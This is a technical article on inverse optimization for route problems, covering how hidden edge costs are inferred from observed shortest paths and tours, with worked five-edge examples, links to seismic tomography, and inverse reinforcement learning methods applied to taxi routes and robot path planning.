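# Inverse optimization on routes: inferring hidden edge costs from optimal paths and tours, and learning objectives from behaviour

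## What it means to infer costs from optimal routes

Inverse optimization is a branch of applied mathematics that infers objectives from decisions. Ordinary optimization computes the best decision for a given objective, such as the lowest total cost, and a set of constraints. Inverse optimization starts with a decision that someone has already made, assumes it was the best or close to it, and computes an objective that would explain it. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey of the field, lists uses in transport, health care and power systems, where the data are drivers' routes, medical treatments and patterns of electricity use.

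Routes are convenient for studying inverse optimization because the chosen route can be seen on a map, the objective is just a sum of edge costs, and good algorithms exist for finding optimal routes when the costs are known.

### Costs, routes and the forward problem

A graph consists of nodes, such as road junctions, and edges that link pairs of nodes, such as the stretches of road between junctions. Each edge is assumed to have a numerical cost to the traveller, which may represent time, distance, money or a personal mixture of factors that includes a dislike of motorways. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its edges.

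The shortest-path problem is to find the cheapest path between a fixed start and target in a graph. Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, solves it quickly as long as no edge cost is negative. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the cheapest tour that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. This is much harder. Twenty nodes that are all directly linked to one another allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

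Both problems have the same algebraic form. Put the edges in some fixed order and collect their costs in a list, the cost vector *c*. Describe a route by a second list of the same length, the route vector *x*, with a one for each edge that the route uses and a zero for each edge that it does not. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the inner product *c·x*, which is exactly the cost of the route. The forward problem is then:

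minimize *c·x* over all *x* in *X*,

where *X* is the set of permitted routes. Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025), in *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems*, write paths and tours in this way. Between the two, only the set *X* and the solver (the algorithm for the forward problem) change.

A network with four nodes and five edges is enough to show most of what follows. A traveller wants to get from *s* to *t* and can go through *a*, through *b*, or directly. The analyst has a first guess at the edge costs, called the prior costs, perhaps taken from a table of driving times.

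| | s–a | a–t | s–b | b–t | s–t | Cost of route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior costs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | |
| Route s–a–t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Route s–b–t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Route s–t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A solver with these costs returns s–b–t or s–t, which tie at 5. The traveller takes s–a–t, which costs 6. If the traveller is minimizing cost over this network, at least one of the prior costs is wrong, and the inverse problem is to find costs that make s–a–t optimal.

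### The cone of consistent costs

A route is cheapest when no rival is cheaper. For an observed route *x*, this means that *c·x ≤ c·y* for every rival *y* in *X*, with one inequality for each rival. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, brought the question into optimization, with seismic waves among their motivating examples. In the five-edge network the whole condition comes to two lines:

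c(s–a) + c(a–t) ≤ c(s–b) + c(b–t)

c(s–a) + c(a–t) ≤ c(s–t)

The prior costs violate both inequalities, since 6 is more than 5. Lowering a–t from 4 to 3 satisfies both, because all three routes then cost 5. Raising b–t to 4 and s–t to 6 also works, because all three routes then cost 6. The consistent costs are all the cost vectors that satisfy the inequalities, and there are infinitely many.

The cost vectors that satisfy every inequality form a convex cone, a bundle of rays from the origin that contains the sum of any two of its vectors. If *c* satisfies the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of *c*, because both sides of each inequality are multiplied by the same number. The sum of two consistent cost vectors is also consistent, because the inequalities can be added line by line. The cone has flat sides because each inequality cuts space in half along a plane through the origin.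 Xu and Zhang (1995), in *An inverse problem of the weighted shortest path problem*, proved that the length vectors under which a given path is shortest form such a polyhedral cone. They also related its extreme directions, the corner rays whose combinations produce the whole cone, to the minimal cutsets of the graph. A cutset is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from start to target, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would do the same.

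The five-edge network has four minimal cutsets, each containing s–t, one of the two edges through *a*, and one of the two edges through *b*. Every route from *s* to *t* crosses each cutset exactly once, so adding one unit of cost to every edge in a cutset raises the cost of every route by one and preserves their ranking. Adding a unit to s–b, b–t or s–t alone raises only the cost of a route that competes with s–a–t. These seven additions, combined in any nonnegative amounts, generate every nonnegative cost vector under which s–a–t is cheapest. For example, adding two units to the cutset {s–a, s–b, s–t} and three to {a–t, b–t, s–t} gives 2, 3, 2, 3, 5, which are the prior costs with one unit taken off a–t.

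That vector lies on the boundary of the cone, where s–a–t ties with its rivals. At (1, 3, 2, 3, 5), which is further inside, the observed route costs 4 and both rivals cost 5. *Algorithms for Inverse Optimization Problems* (Ahmadian, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that costs in the interior of the cone make the given routes the only optimal ones.

The cone creates two problems in every application. First, it contains the all-zero vector, under which every route costs nothing and is therefore optimal, so this vector fits any behaviour without explaining it. Second, routes alone cannot determine the scale of the costs. If 1, 3, 2, 3, 5 is consistent, so is 10, 30, 20, 30, 50, and the units could be minutes or tens of minutes. At best, routes reveal the costs of edges relative to one another. Chan and colleagues point out that a normalization usually fixes the scale. Requiring the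 costs to add up to one, for example, also excludes the all-zero vector. Other ambiguities remain after normalization, as the seven moves suggest.

How much an observed route narrows the cone depends on the alternative routes. If the same five edges can be travelled in both directions, they allow exactly one tour through all four nodes, s–a–t–b–s, so any costs are consistent with observing it. More observations help when they come from the same costs, because each adds inequalities that the cost vector must satisfy.

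Sometimes no set of strictly positive costs can make every observed route optimal. Suppose one traveller goes from *s* to *b* through *a* and *t*, and another goes from *s* to *t* through *b*. For the first route to be cheapest, c(s–a) + c(a–t) + c(b–t) can be at most c(s–b). For the second, c(s–b) + c(b–t) can be at most c(s–a) + c(a–t). Adding the two inequalities gives 2 × c(b–t) ≤ 0, which rules out strictly positive costs. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, describe this as the normal difficulty with noisy data, where only trivial costs may make every observed path optimal. The usual remedy is to let routes be nearly optimal and penalize the shortfall. Chan and colleagues call methods that require a perfect fit "classical" and those that allow an imperfect fit "data-driven".

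### Recovering costs, predicting routes, imposing routes

The same inequalities serve three different purposes, and a method that succeeds at one of them can fail at another.

An analyst may want the true costs for their own sake, which is the most demanding aim. For example, a transport economist who wants to know how much people would pay to save ten minutes needs the trade-off that travellers actually make between money and time, at least up to scale. Chan and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for an estimator as the data grow. Under risk consistency, its fit approaches the best fit that any parameters could achieve. Under parameter consistency, the estimate approaches the true parameters. This requires extra assumptions, such as an objective that is strictly convex (curved everywhere, so that the best decision shifts smoothly with the parameters). Route costs don't meet that condition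 because they are linear in the route vector.

Predicting routes requires less information than recovering the true costs. Any positive multiple of the true costs predicts every route correctly, so the scale doesn't need to be known. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) goes further and tries to learn the decision rather than the objective, because when a linear problem has a unique best decision, that decision is at a corner of the feasible set, and many objectives have the same best corner.

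That works for repetitions of the same trip but can fail for new trips, as the small network shows. The candidate cost vectors 1, 3, 2, 3, 5 and 3, 1, 3, 2, 5 both give s–a–t a cost of 4 and each of its two rivals a cost of 5, so no number of trips from *s* to *t* can distinguish them. For a trip from *a* to *b* on two-way roads, the first vector gives a cost of 3 through *s* and 6 through *t*, while the second gives 6 through *s* and 3 through *t*. The two vectors imply different best routes, so one of them is wrong about this trip even though both fit the original data perfectly. A test on unseen pairs of start and target is therefore much more informative than a test on the trips that produced the estimate.

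The third aim is to change the costs so that people take a route they would not otherwise take. Here the prior costs are the real ones, and the adjustment is unknown. A toll of 1 on b–t and on s–t makes all three routes cost 6, and a toll of 2 on each makes s–a–t strictly cheapest. Zhang and Liu (1999) give the case of a planning authority that wants to make one particular path between two towns the quickest while spending as little as possible on road improvements. A similar problem arises in telecommunication networks. Many routing protocols send data along shortest paths, using link lengths set by an administrator, who has to find lengths that produce the desired traffic pattern. Ahmadian and colleagues note that in one common protocol the lengths must be whole numbers no larger than 63. Uniqueness matters a great deal because a tie lets some traffic take another route.

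Calculating tolls and estimating a traveller's costs can involve identical arithmetic, which is probably why people confuse the two. In the example, the vector 2, 4, 2, 4, 6 is a correct choice of tolls for making s–a–t tie with its rival routes, but it is only one of infinitely many guesses about what the traveller cares about. The rest of the discussion is mostly about recovery and prediction.

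### Road networks as decision processes

A second research community studies nearly the same problem using different terms. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, which a survey by Arora and Doshi (2021) describes as the dominant way of modelling the observed agent. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, which leads to a next state, possibly by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. Each step also brings a reward, a number that the agent wants to accumulate, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

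Reinforcement learning finds a good policy from known rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They identify the same problem as above, that many reward functions fit the behaviour. For example, an all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, just as all-zero costs make every route optimal.

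A road network can be modelled as a Markov decision process in which each node is a state and each edge out of a node is an action. Choosing an edge always leads to the node at its far end. The reward is the negative of the edge cost, so maximising total reward minimises total cost. The target is an absorbing state, which the traveller never leaves and where no further costs arise. Later costs are not discounted. Zimmermann and Frejinger show that the shortest-path problem is this deterministic special case of a Markov decision process.

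One can solve the process backwards from the target *t*. V(i) is the lowest cost of getting from node *i* to *t*, so V(t) is 0. At every other node, V(i) is the smallest value of c(i–j) + V(j) over the edges that leave it. With the prior costs, V(a) is 4, V(b) is 3 and V(s) is 5. The traveller who sets off from *s* towards *a* can reach *t* at a cost of 6 at best, one unit more than the minimum.

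This way of writing the problem also shortens the list of inequalities. Suppose each node i has a number V(i), with V(t) = 0, such that V(i) ≤ c(i–j) + V(j) for every edge, with equality along the observed route. Adding up the equalities shows that the observed route costs exactly V(s), and adding up the inequalities along any other route shows that it costs at least V(s), so the observed route is cheapest. This check needs only one condition per edge, whereas a large city has too many routes to list. The conditions that Chan and colleagues give for an inverse Markov decision process have the same form, with one inequality for each action and an equality for the action the agent took.

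The two fields overlap so much that Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies IRL as a form of inverse optimization. They developed separately, though, and Chan and colleagues note how little the fields borrowed from each other. For roads, IRL is the more general of the two because it allows for actions with uncertain results. It also often starts from a full policy, which includes the choice at nodes like *b* that the observed traveller never reached. Tours are harder to express in IRL because a travelling salesman's next move depends on which nodes remain. The state has to include every node visited so far, so a tour of twenty nodes needs about five million states. Work on tours has therefore mostly kept to formulations based on route vectors and solvers.

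### Comparing one case with another

Applications differ so much in data and method that their results are hard to compare. For each one, it helps to ask what the analyst observes, what criterion selects a single cost vector from the cone, and how the analyst measures success.

The observation in the five-edge network is ideal because it includes one complete route, a known start and target, and a correct map. Real data may instead consist of travel times without routes, or of thousands of routes from unidentified people whose costs differ.

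The inequalities don't determine which costs to choose from the cone, so the analyst has to add an assumption, and the inferred costs depend on it. The analyst can favor costs close to prior ones, or require a margin, which is a minimum gap in cost between the observed route and its rivals. Another option is to assume a theory of how people make mistakes. The analyst can also compute edge costs from features such as length and road type, so that a few weights determine thousands of costs.

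Success can also be measured in several ways. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) names the two most common measures of misfit. Decision loss is the distance between the observed decision and the nearest optimal one. In the example, under the prior costs, the nearest optimal route vector is that of s–t, which differs from the observed one in three entries, so the loss is √3, or about 1.73. Suboptimality loss is the extra cost of the observed decision, here 6 − 5 = 1. Dividing all the prior costs by 100 leaves the decision loss at 1.73, because the optimal routes don't change, but reduces the suboptimality loss to 0.01. So without a normalization, an algorithm that minimizes suboptimality loss can bring it to zero by setting every cost to zero.

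## Road networks and earthquakes: adjusting costs until known paths are shortest

One way to choose among consistent costs is to change the prior costs as little as possible. Burton and Toint proposed this in 1992 for traffic planning and seismic tomography. Traffic planners have a table of edge costs and know some of the routes that drivers take, but drivers often judge the cost of a trip differently from the table. The planners therefore want new costs that make the known routes shortest and stay near the old ones. Seismic tomography maps the inside of the Earth from the waves that earthquakes send through it. The nodes are cells of rock, and the cost of an edge is the time a wave needs to pass from one cell to the next. The prior costs come from what geologists already know about the rock.

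Write c̄ for the prior costs and *c* for the new ones. The problem is then:

minimize ½ Σ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)²

over all nonnegative costs *c* for which each required path costs no more than any rival with the same start and target. The solution is the point in the cone of consistent costs that lies nearest to the prior costs. Exactly one such point always exists, because the cone is convex and contains at least the all-zero vector.

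### Drivers' routes and seismic arrival times

Seismic waves are analogous to drivers because, by Fermat's principle, a seismic ray follows a path of least travel time. Moser uses this principle to compute rays in *The shortest path method for seismic ray tracing in complicated media*. He covers part of the Earth with nodes, connects neighbouring ones, weights each connection by travel time and looks for shortest paths.

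A seismic station records when a wave arrives, however, and not which way it came. Fichtner, Ritsema and Thrastarson (2025), in *A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography*, explain how seismologists use that number. They subtract the arrival time that a reference model of the Earth predicts and attribute the difference to the rock along the ray. One wave that passed deep beneath the Pacific arrived about 9 seconds late, while another that passed beneath Eurasia came 5 seconds early. In the simplest method, each such delay gives one linear equation:

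Δt = Σ Δsⱼ · lⱼ

Here lⱼ is the length of the ray inside cell *j*, and Δsⱼ is the unknown correction to the cell's slowness (one divided by the wave's speed).

Arrival times fix the scale of the costs because the left-hand side is in seconds. Doubling the slowness of every cell would leave the shortest routes unchanged, but it would double every predicted travel time and contradict the records. In tomography, the path is usually calculated. *Distributed Proximal Stein Variational Gradient Descent Algorithm for Large-scale Bayesian Inference* (2026) computes first-arrival times from a model of wave speeds and then, if needed, traces the rays back from receiver to source.

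The 1992 method suits traffic planning better than seismology because its input is a list of paths and it cannot use recorded times. Burton and Toint were already working on bounds for the total cost of a path, which would allow the method to use arrival times. Adding these bounds makes the problem much harder.

### Closing one island at a time

Even when the data are paths, the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The algorithm avoids listing them all by running a shortest-path search to find the ones it needs. It adapts a general method by Goldfarb and Idnani for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

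1. Set the costs equal to the prior costs.
2. From the start of each required path, compute the shortest paths to all the nodes on it.
3. Look for nodes that the shortest path reaches through a different last edge than the required path does. Trace both paths back to the node where they separated. The two branches enclose an "island", whose excess is the cost of the detour minus the cost of the required stretch. A negative excess means that the detour is cheaper, so an inequality fails.
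4. Take the island with the most negative excess, require its two sides to cost the same, and solve the least-squares problem again with the islands collected so far. Drop any island that no longer needs to be held in balance.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no island has a negative excess.

The paper illustrates islands on a network with eight nodes and thirteen one-way edges. Nodes 1 to 4 form an upper row and nodes 5 to 8 a lower one, and edge *j* has a prior cost of *j*. One required path, 1–2–6–7–8, costs 1 + 5 + 12 + 13 = 31. The shortest path between the same ends, 1–2–3–4–8, costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 13. The paths separate at node 2 and meet again at node 8. Between those nodes, the detour costs 12 and the required stretch costs 30, so the excess is 12 − 30 = −18.

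If this were the only required path, the correction would be easy. The sum of squared changes is smallest when all six edges of the island change by the same amount. Each edge on the detour would rise by 3 and each on the required stretch would fall by 3, so both sides would cost 21.

A second required path, 5–6–7–4, costs 33, while the detour 5–2–3–4 costs 13. Its excess of −20 is the worst, so the algorithm treats this island first and moves each of its six edges by 3⅓. The islands share three edges, so this step also reduces the other excess from −18 to −8. Balancing both islands together then gives the solution. Each edge moves by about 2.44 if it lies on the island that began at −20 and by about 1.78 if it lies on the one that began at −18, and a shared edge moves by the sum of the two. The edge from 6 to 7 lies on both required paths and falls most, from 12 to 7.78. The path 1–2–6–7–8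 now costs 23.22, the same as the alternative path. Four of the thirteen edges lie on neither island and keep their prior costs.

Burton and Toint wrote the algorithm in Fortran and tried it on a random graph, a rectangular grid and the road graphs of two cities. Five of their seven tests follow.

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Required paths | Full steps | Binding constraints at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
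| City 1, paths forming a tree | 246 | 351 | 245 | 35 | 32 |
| City 1, paths between two sets of nodes | 246 | 351 | 6,724 | 167 | 132 |
| City 2, paths between two sets of nodes | 822 | 1,447 | 6,806 | 468 | 229 |
| Random graph, random paths | 500 | 1,469 | 100 | 436 | 381 |
| Grid, paths from one side to the others | 3,600 | 7,063 | 650 | 171 | 162 |

In the first city, 6,724 required paths led to only 132 binding constraints, probably because so many of the paths shared streets that one island could supply the constraint for all of them. The grid of 3,600 nodes needed just 171 full steps. The random graph was less favourable, with almost four binding constraints per required path. The tests were meant only to show that the computation was feasible, and they did. The researchers generated the required paths from the graphs instead of collecting them from drivers, and they had no true costs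 to compare the answers with.

While the paper was under review, Stephen Vavasis proposed a formulation that needs no search for islands. It adds a variable w(i,j) for the cost of the shortest path from each node *i* to each node *j*. For every edge from *k* to *j* it requires w(i,j) ≤ w(i,k) + c(k–j), and it sets w(i,i) to zero. It also requires w(i,j) to be at least the cost of any required path from *i* to *j*. With *n* nodes, *m* edges and *p* required paths, there are at most mn + n + p constraints, so standard methods can solve the problem in polynomial time (the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size). However, the formulation adds *n*² variables, which is 60,516 for the smaller city and almost 13 million for the grid. When all the required paths start from one node and form a tree, one label per node is enough, and *On Correcting Inputs* (2015) uses that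 shorter version.

### Absolute distance needs one shortest-path search

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in a paper also titled *Inverse Optimization*, measured the change in costs by absolute distance, Σ |cᵢ − c̄ᵢ|, and used linear-programming duality to arrive at a much simpler procedure. A linear program minimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. Its dual is a second linear program with one variable for each constraint, and in the shortest-path problem these variables are numbers attached to the nodes. A permitted decision is optimal exactly when it and some values of the dual variables together satisfy a list of linear conditions. In the inverse problem the decision is fixed and the costs are unknown, but the conditions are still jointly linear in the costs and the dual variables. Absolute distance also becomes linear once each change is split into an increase and a decrease, so the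 inverse of a linear program is another linear program.

For a single observed path, the adjustment takes one shortest-path search with the prior costs. The search gives d(*i*), the lowest cost of getting from the start to each node *i*. The reduced cost of an edge from *i* to *j* is d(*i*) + c(*i*–*j*) − d(*j*), the extra cost of reaching *j* through that edge instead of by the cheapest path. The method lowers the cost of each edge on the observed path by its reduced cost and leaves the other edges unchanged. The observed path then costs d(*t*), the original minimum cost of reaching the destination *t*. No other path costs less, because every edge still satisfies d(*j*) ≤ d(*i*) + c(*i*–*j*) under the adjusted costs.

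The total change equals the cost of the observed path minus the cost of the shortest one. *Inverse optimization problems with multiple weight functions* (Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga, 2022) gives a short proof that no smaller total is enough. Changing one edge's cost by one unit narrows the gap between two paths by at most one unit, so the changes must add up to at least the gap. In a twelve-node example from *Inverse Optimization, Part II* (Ahuja and Orlin, 1998), the given path costs 130 and the shortest costs 95. The method reduces the costs of three edges on the given path by 10, 10 and 15, which add up to the difference of 35.

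In the five-edge network, the shortest paths from *s* to *a*, *b* and *t* cost 2, 2 and 5. The reduced cost of edge a–t is 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, and that of s–a is zero. The recipe therefore lowers the cost of a–t from 4 to 3, a total change of 1 on the observed route. Minimizing squared distance instead spreads the correction over all five edges.

| Measure of change | s–a | a–t | s–b | b–t | s–t | Cost of every route |
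|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior costs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6, 5 and 5 |
| Absolute distance (one solution) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Squared distance | 1.625 | 3.625 | 2.125 | 3.125 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Largest single change (one solution) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 2.17 | 3.17 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Absolute distance doesn't determine which edge of the observed route had too high a cost. Lowering s–a from 2 to 1 is the same total change as lowering a–t by 1, and so is any split of that unit between them. The recipe puts the whole correction on a–t only because it measures distances from the start. If it measured them from the target, it would put the correction on s–a. Squared distance has a unique answer, which divides the correction evenly between the two edges, but the observation contains no information about how to divide it.

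The last row of the table minimizes the largest change to any edge. A detour followed by a return along the observed route forms a loop, and the changes to the loop's edges must together close the gap of 1. The loop through the direct road has three edges, so at least one must change by ⅓ or more. The loop through *b* has four edges and would need a change of only ¼. Ahuja and Orlin show that the general problem can be solved by finding the loop with the lowest average cost per edge, counting costs on the return journey as negative, which fast algorithms can do. Minimizing the number of edges that change, regardless of the size of the changes, is far harder. *The Restricted Inverse Optimal Value Problem on Shortest Path* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this version is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

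A toll authority chooses the measure as a matter of policy. Minimizing absolute distance keeps the sum of the tolls low, while minimizing the largest single change keeps any one toll from being extreme. For someone inferring costs, the measure is an assumption about the errors in the prior costs. Squared distance suits a table with independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size on every edge, while absolute distance suits one that is mostly right but contains a few large mistakes.

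This method can fail when a single correction has to work for several cost vectors at once, as when cars and lorries have different costs but must pay the same tolls. Bérczi and colleagues show that the best correction may then have to change the costs of edges off the observed path, and may need fractions even if all the original costs are whole numbers. In one of their examples, a whole-number correction must total at least 2, but allowing halves lowers the total to 1.5. Linear programming still solves the problem in polynomial time.

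Ahuja and Orlin also proved that if any problem, not just one on a network, can be solved in polynomial time for every linear cost function, then so can its inverse, when the change in costs is measured by absolute distance or by the largest single change. To test proposed costs, one runs the solver for the forward problem. If the observed decision costs no more than the solver's answer, the proposed costs make it optimal. Otherwise, the solver's answer supplies a violated inequality, as a detour does in the island algorithm. The proof relies on the ellipsoid method, which they considered impractical for large problems. The theorem doesn't cover tours, because nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the travelling-salesman problem.

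### Prescribing the cost of the shortest path

Arrival times add a different kind of constraint. If the first wave arrives after 7 seconds, then every path must take at least 7 seconds and some path must take no more than 7. The first requirement is a list of linear inequalities like the ones above, but the second is an "or" over the paths. This makes the problem non-convex, and all the methods so far depend on convexity.

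The five-edge network shows this. Suppose the shortest path from *s* to *t* must cost at most 4. Lowering s–t from 5 to 4 achieves that, and so does lowering b–t from 3 to 2. Halfway between these two solutions, s–t costs 4.5 and b–t costs 2.5, so the shortest path costs 4.5, which is over the limit. A method that keeps moving toward better solutions can therefore get stuck in one region while the best solution lies in another. Finding the best solution to the inverse shortest-path problem with upper bounds on shortest-path costs is NP-complete, and the algorithm proposed for it in 1997 aims only for a local optimum.

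An inverse optimal value problem involves adjusting costs so that the optimal total cost equals a given number. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, it is NP-hard for linear programs in general, and also for networks in which several pairs of nodes each have a target distance. A seismologist with many stations and earthquakes faces a problem close to the network case.

The problem becomes easy again if the path is specified as well as its cost, because there is no longer a choice of which path should have that cost. *Restricted inverse optimal value problem on linear programming* (Jia, Guan and Pardalos, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that makes a given path shortest, with a cost of exactly *K*, when changes to edge costs are measured by weighted absolute distance. With *K* = 7 in the five-edge network, the cost of s–a–t must rise by 1 and that of each rival path by at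 least 2, for a total change of 5.

The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues solves a related problem on trees, minimizing the largest weighted change. In their example, the aim is to set prices rather than infer preferences. A bandwidth provider reserves one route for emergency communication and wants to price it at exactly *D*, with no other route cheaper, while keeping the largest change to any link's price small. Their two algorithms matched general linear-programming solvers on all 599 test instances. On comb-shaped trees with 100,000 edges, the commercial solver Gurobi took a median of 284 seconds, while the new algorithms took about one second.

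### How much of the answer comes from the prior costs

Minimal adjustment needs prior costs to start from, which Zimmermann and Frejinger consider reasonable in some applications, such as tomography. Its weakness for inference is that the data can correct the prior costs only where the two conflict. If the traveller in the five-edge network had taken the direct road, every method above would have returned the prior costs unchanged, whether or not they were right. Single edges can also keep their prior costs whether or not those are right, as four did in the eight-node example. An analyst who reads the output as a list of inferred costs should check which of them changed.

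The result also depends on how the mapmaker divided the roads. Suppose the direct road from *s* to *t* appears as two edges of 2.5 each instead of one edge of 5. The journey is the same, but the squared-distance solution now makes every route cost 5.33 instead of 5.25, because the correction can be spread over an extra edge. Weighting the edges could prevent this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

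Knowing how costs are related can remove some of this arbitrariness. Burton and Toint (1994), in *On the use of an inverse shortest paths algorithm*, extended their method to linearly correlated costs, again with traffic and tomography in mind. If s–a and s–b are the same kind of road, for example, an analyst could require them to have equal costs. The squared-distance solution in the five-edge network then assigns 1.875 to each of those edges, 3.375 to both a–t and b–t, and 5.25 to s–t. The observation about *a* now also affects the road to *b*, and most of the correction moves to a–t, where the prior costs of the two routes through *a* and *b* differed.

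Tomography depends on choices in the same way, even though its data are much richer. Fichtner and colleagues compare five recent models of the Earth's mantle that differ visibly even at large scales, although each is the best explanation of the seismograms under its makers' methods. They conclude that the true uncertainty is larger than the error estimates for individual models suggest, because the effects of reasonable but subjective choices accumulate. They recommend collecting deliberately dissimilar models that all explain the data. An analyst of routes could similarly start from several different sets of prior costs and check which conclusions hold for all of them.

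Minimal adjustment is also poor at predicting the routes it was fitted to. Whenever the prior costs violate an inequality, the nearest consistent costs lie on the boundary of the cone, where the observed route ties with a rival. All three fitted rows in the table have such ties, and a solver using them could return any of the three routes. *On Correcting Inputs* avoids ties by requiring every path in the given tree to cost less than its rivals by a fixed margin. In the five-edge network, a margin of 1 doubles all the squared-distance changes, so that s–a–t costs 4.5 and both rivals cost 5.5. The size of the margin is another number that the data don't determine.

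A more serious difficulty arises when travellers disagree. The method assumes that every required path is optimal under the same cost vector, and it cannot detect when this is false, because the all-zero vector satisfies every inequality. The previous section described two travellers whose routes rule out strictly positive costs, one going from *s* to *b* through *a* and *t*, the other from *s* to *t* through *b*. The squared-distance solution for these routes is 0.67 for s–a, 2.67 for a–t, 3.33 for s–b, 0 for b–t and 5 for s–t. Both routes are optimal under these costs only because the road between *b* and *t* has zero cost. It is more likely that the two travellers have different costs, or that one of them took a poor route.

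## Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh: inverse reinforcement learning on a road map

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2008) used GPS records of taxi trips to infer what makes a road costly to drivers in Pittsburgh. Adjusting prior costs as little as possible works poorly on such data, because taxi drivers choose different routes from one another and vary their own. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore treated route choice as random, with lower-cost routes more likely.

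They also stopped treating the cost of each edge as a separate unknown. An edge has features, such as its length, its speed category or the turn that leads onto it, and its cost is a weighted sum of them:

c(edge) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … = θ·f

The same weights θ apply throughout the city. A route's feature counts are the totals of the features along it, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and the route's cost is θ times those counts. The weights also give costs for streets that no driver in the data used, and the analyst needs no prior costs.

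### Two early algorithms and their ambiguity

Ng and Russell's first algorithm, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, applies when the analyst knows the agent's whole policy. The policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads on average to states worth at least as much as those that any other action leads to. Let V list the value of each state under the policy, and let P(a) be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action *a*. The condition is then

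P(chosen action) V ≥ P(a) V for every other action *a*, in every state.

Since V is linear in the rewards, these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, like the ones that define the cone of consistent costs. To pick one solution, Ng and Russell maximized the gap between the chosen action and the second-best one, summed over all states. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), an added cap on the rewards stops the gap from growing without limit, and a penalty on their total size favours solutions in which most rewards are zero.

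In the five-edge network, the traveller has a choice only at *s*. If costs must lie between 0 and 6 and the penalty is small, the linear program assigns 0 to both edges of s–a–t, 6 to the direct road and a total of 6 to s–b and b–t. If the penalty exceeds ½ per unit of cost, the program sets every cost to zero. The size of these costs depends on the cap and the penalty, not on the observed route. Ng and Russell presented their ways of choosing a reward as heuristics.

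Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, no longer tried to find the correct reward. They could both drive competently, they wrote, but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Their aim was a learner that does as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard. This is possible because cost depends only on feature counts. Two policies with the same average counts have the same average cost, whatever the weights are. If the counts differ by a distance of at most ε, the costs differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less. The algorithm works as follows:

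1. Start with any policy and compute its average feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Some mixture of the policies on the list then comes within ε of the expert's feature counts. To follow a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random before the trip and uses it throughout. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also pointed out that the weights from step 2 may differ from the expert's.

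Matching feature counts does not determine how often each route is taken. Suppose the prior costs in the five-edge network are lengths in kilometres, length is the only feature, and a traveller's trips from *s* to *t* average 5.2 km. A model that matches this average must assign 20% of trips to s–a–t, the 6 km route. The other 80% could all go through *b*, or all take the direct road. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion study of the same taxi drivers, describes a hypothetical driver who travels 136.3 miles on interstates and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by having the driver go in circles on one trip and avoid interstates and bridges on all the others.

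### Planning with a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted robots to choose paths across open country as a human teacher would. Their method requires the teacher's path to beat every rival, and to beat very different rivals by more:

cost of teacher's path ≤ cost of rival − L(rival) + ζ

The loss L measures how far the rival departs from the teacher's path, for example by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The slack ζ allows a violation, but the method looks for weights that keep both the total slack and the sum of squared weights small. All-zero weights now require slack, because they give the teacher's path no lead over its rivals.

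In the five-edge network, let L be the number of edges in a rival route that are not on the observed route s–a–t. L is 2 for s–b–t and 1 for the direct road. Under the costs 1, 3, 2, 3, 5 from the first example, s–a–t costs 4 and both rivals cost 5. The direct road meets its required margin of 1, but s–b–t would have to cost 6 to meet its margin of 2, so the slack is 1.

As in the island algorithm, training needs only the rival that violates its inequality most. The algorithm finds this rival by temporarily lowering the cost of every place by the loss for going there, so that paths with mistakes are favored, and then running an ordinary planner. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm that saves time by estimating the remaining distance. The algorithm then raises the weights of features that the planner's path used more than the teacher's path did, lowers the weights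 of those it used less, shrinks all the weights slightly and repeats.

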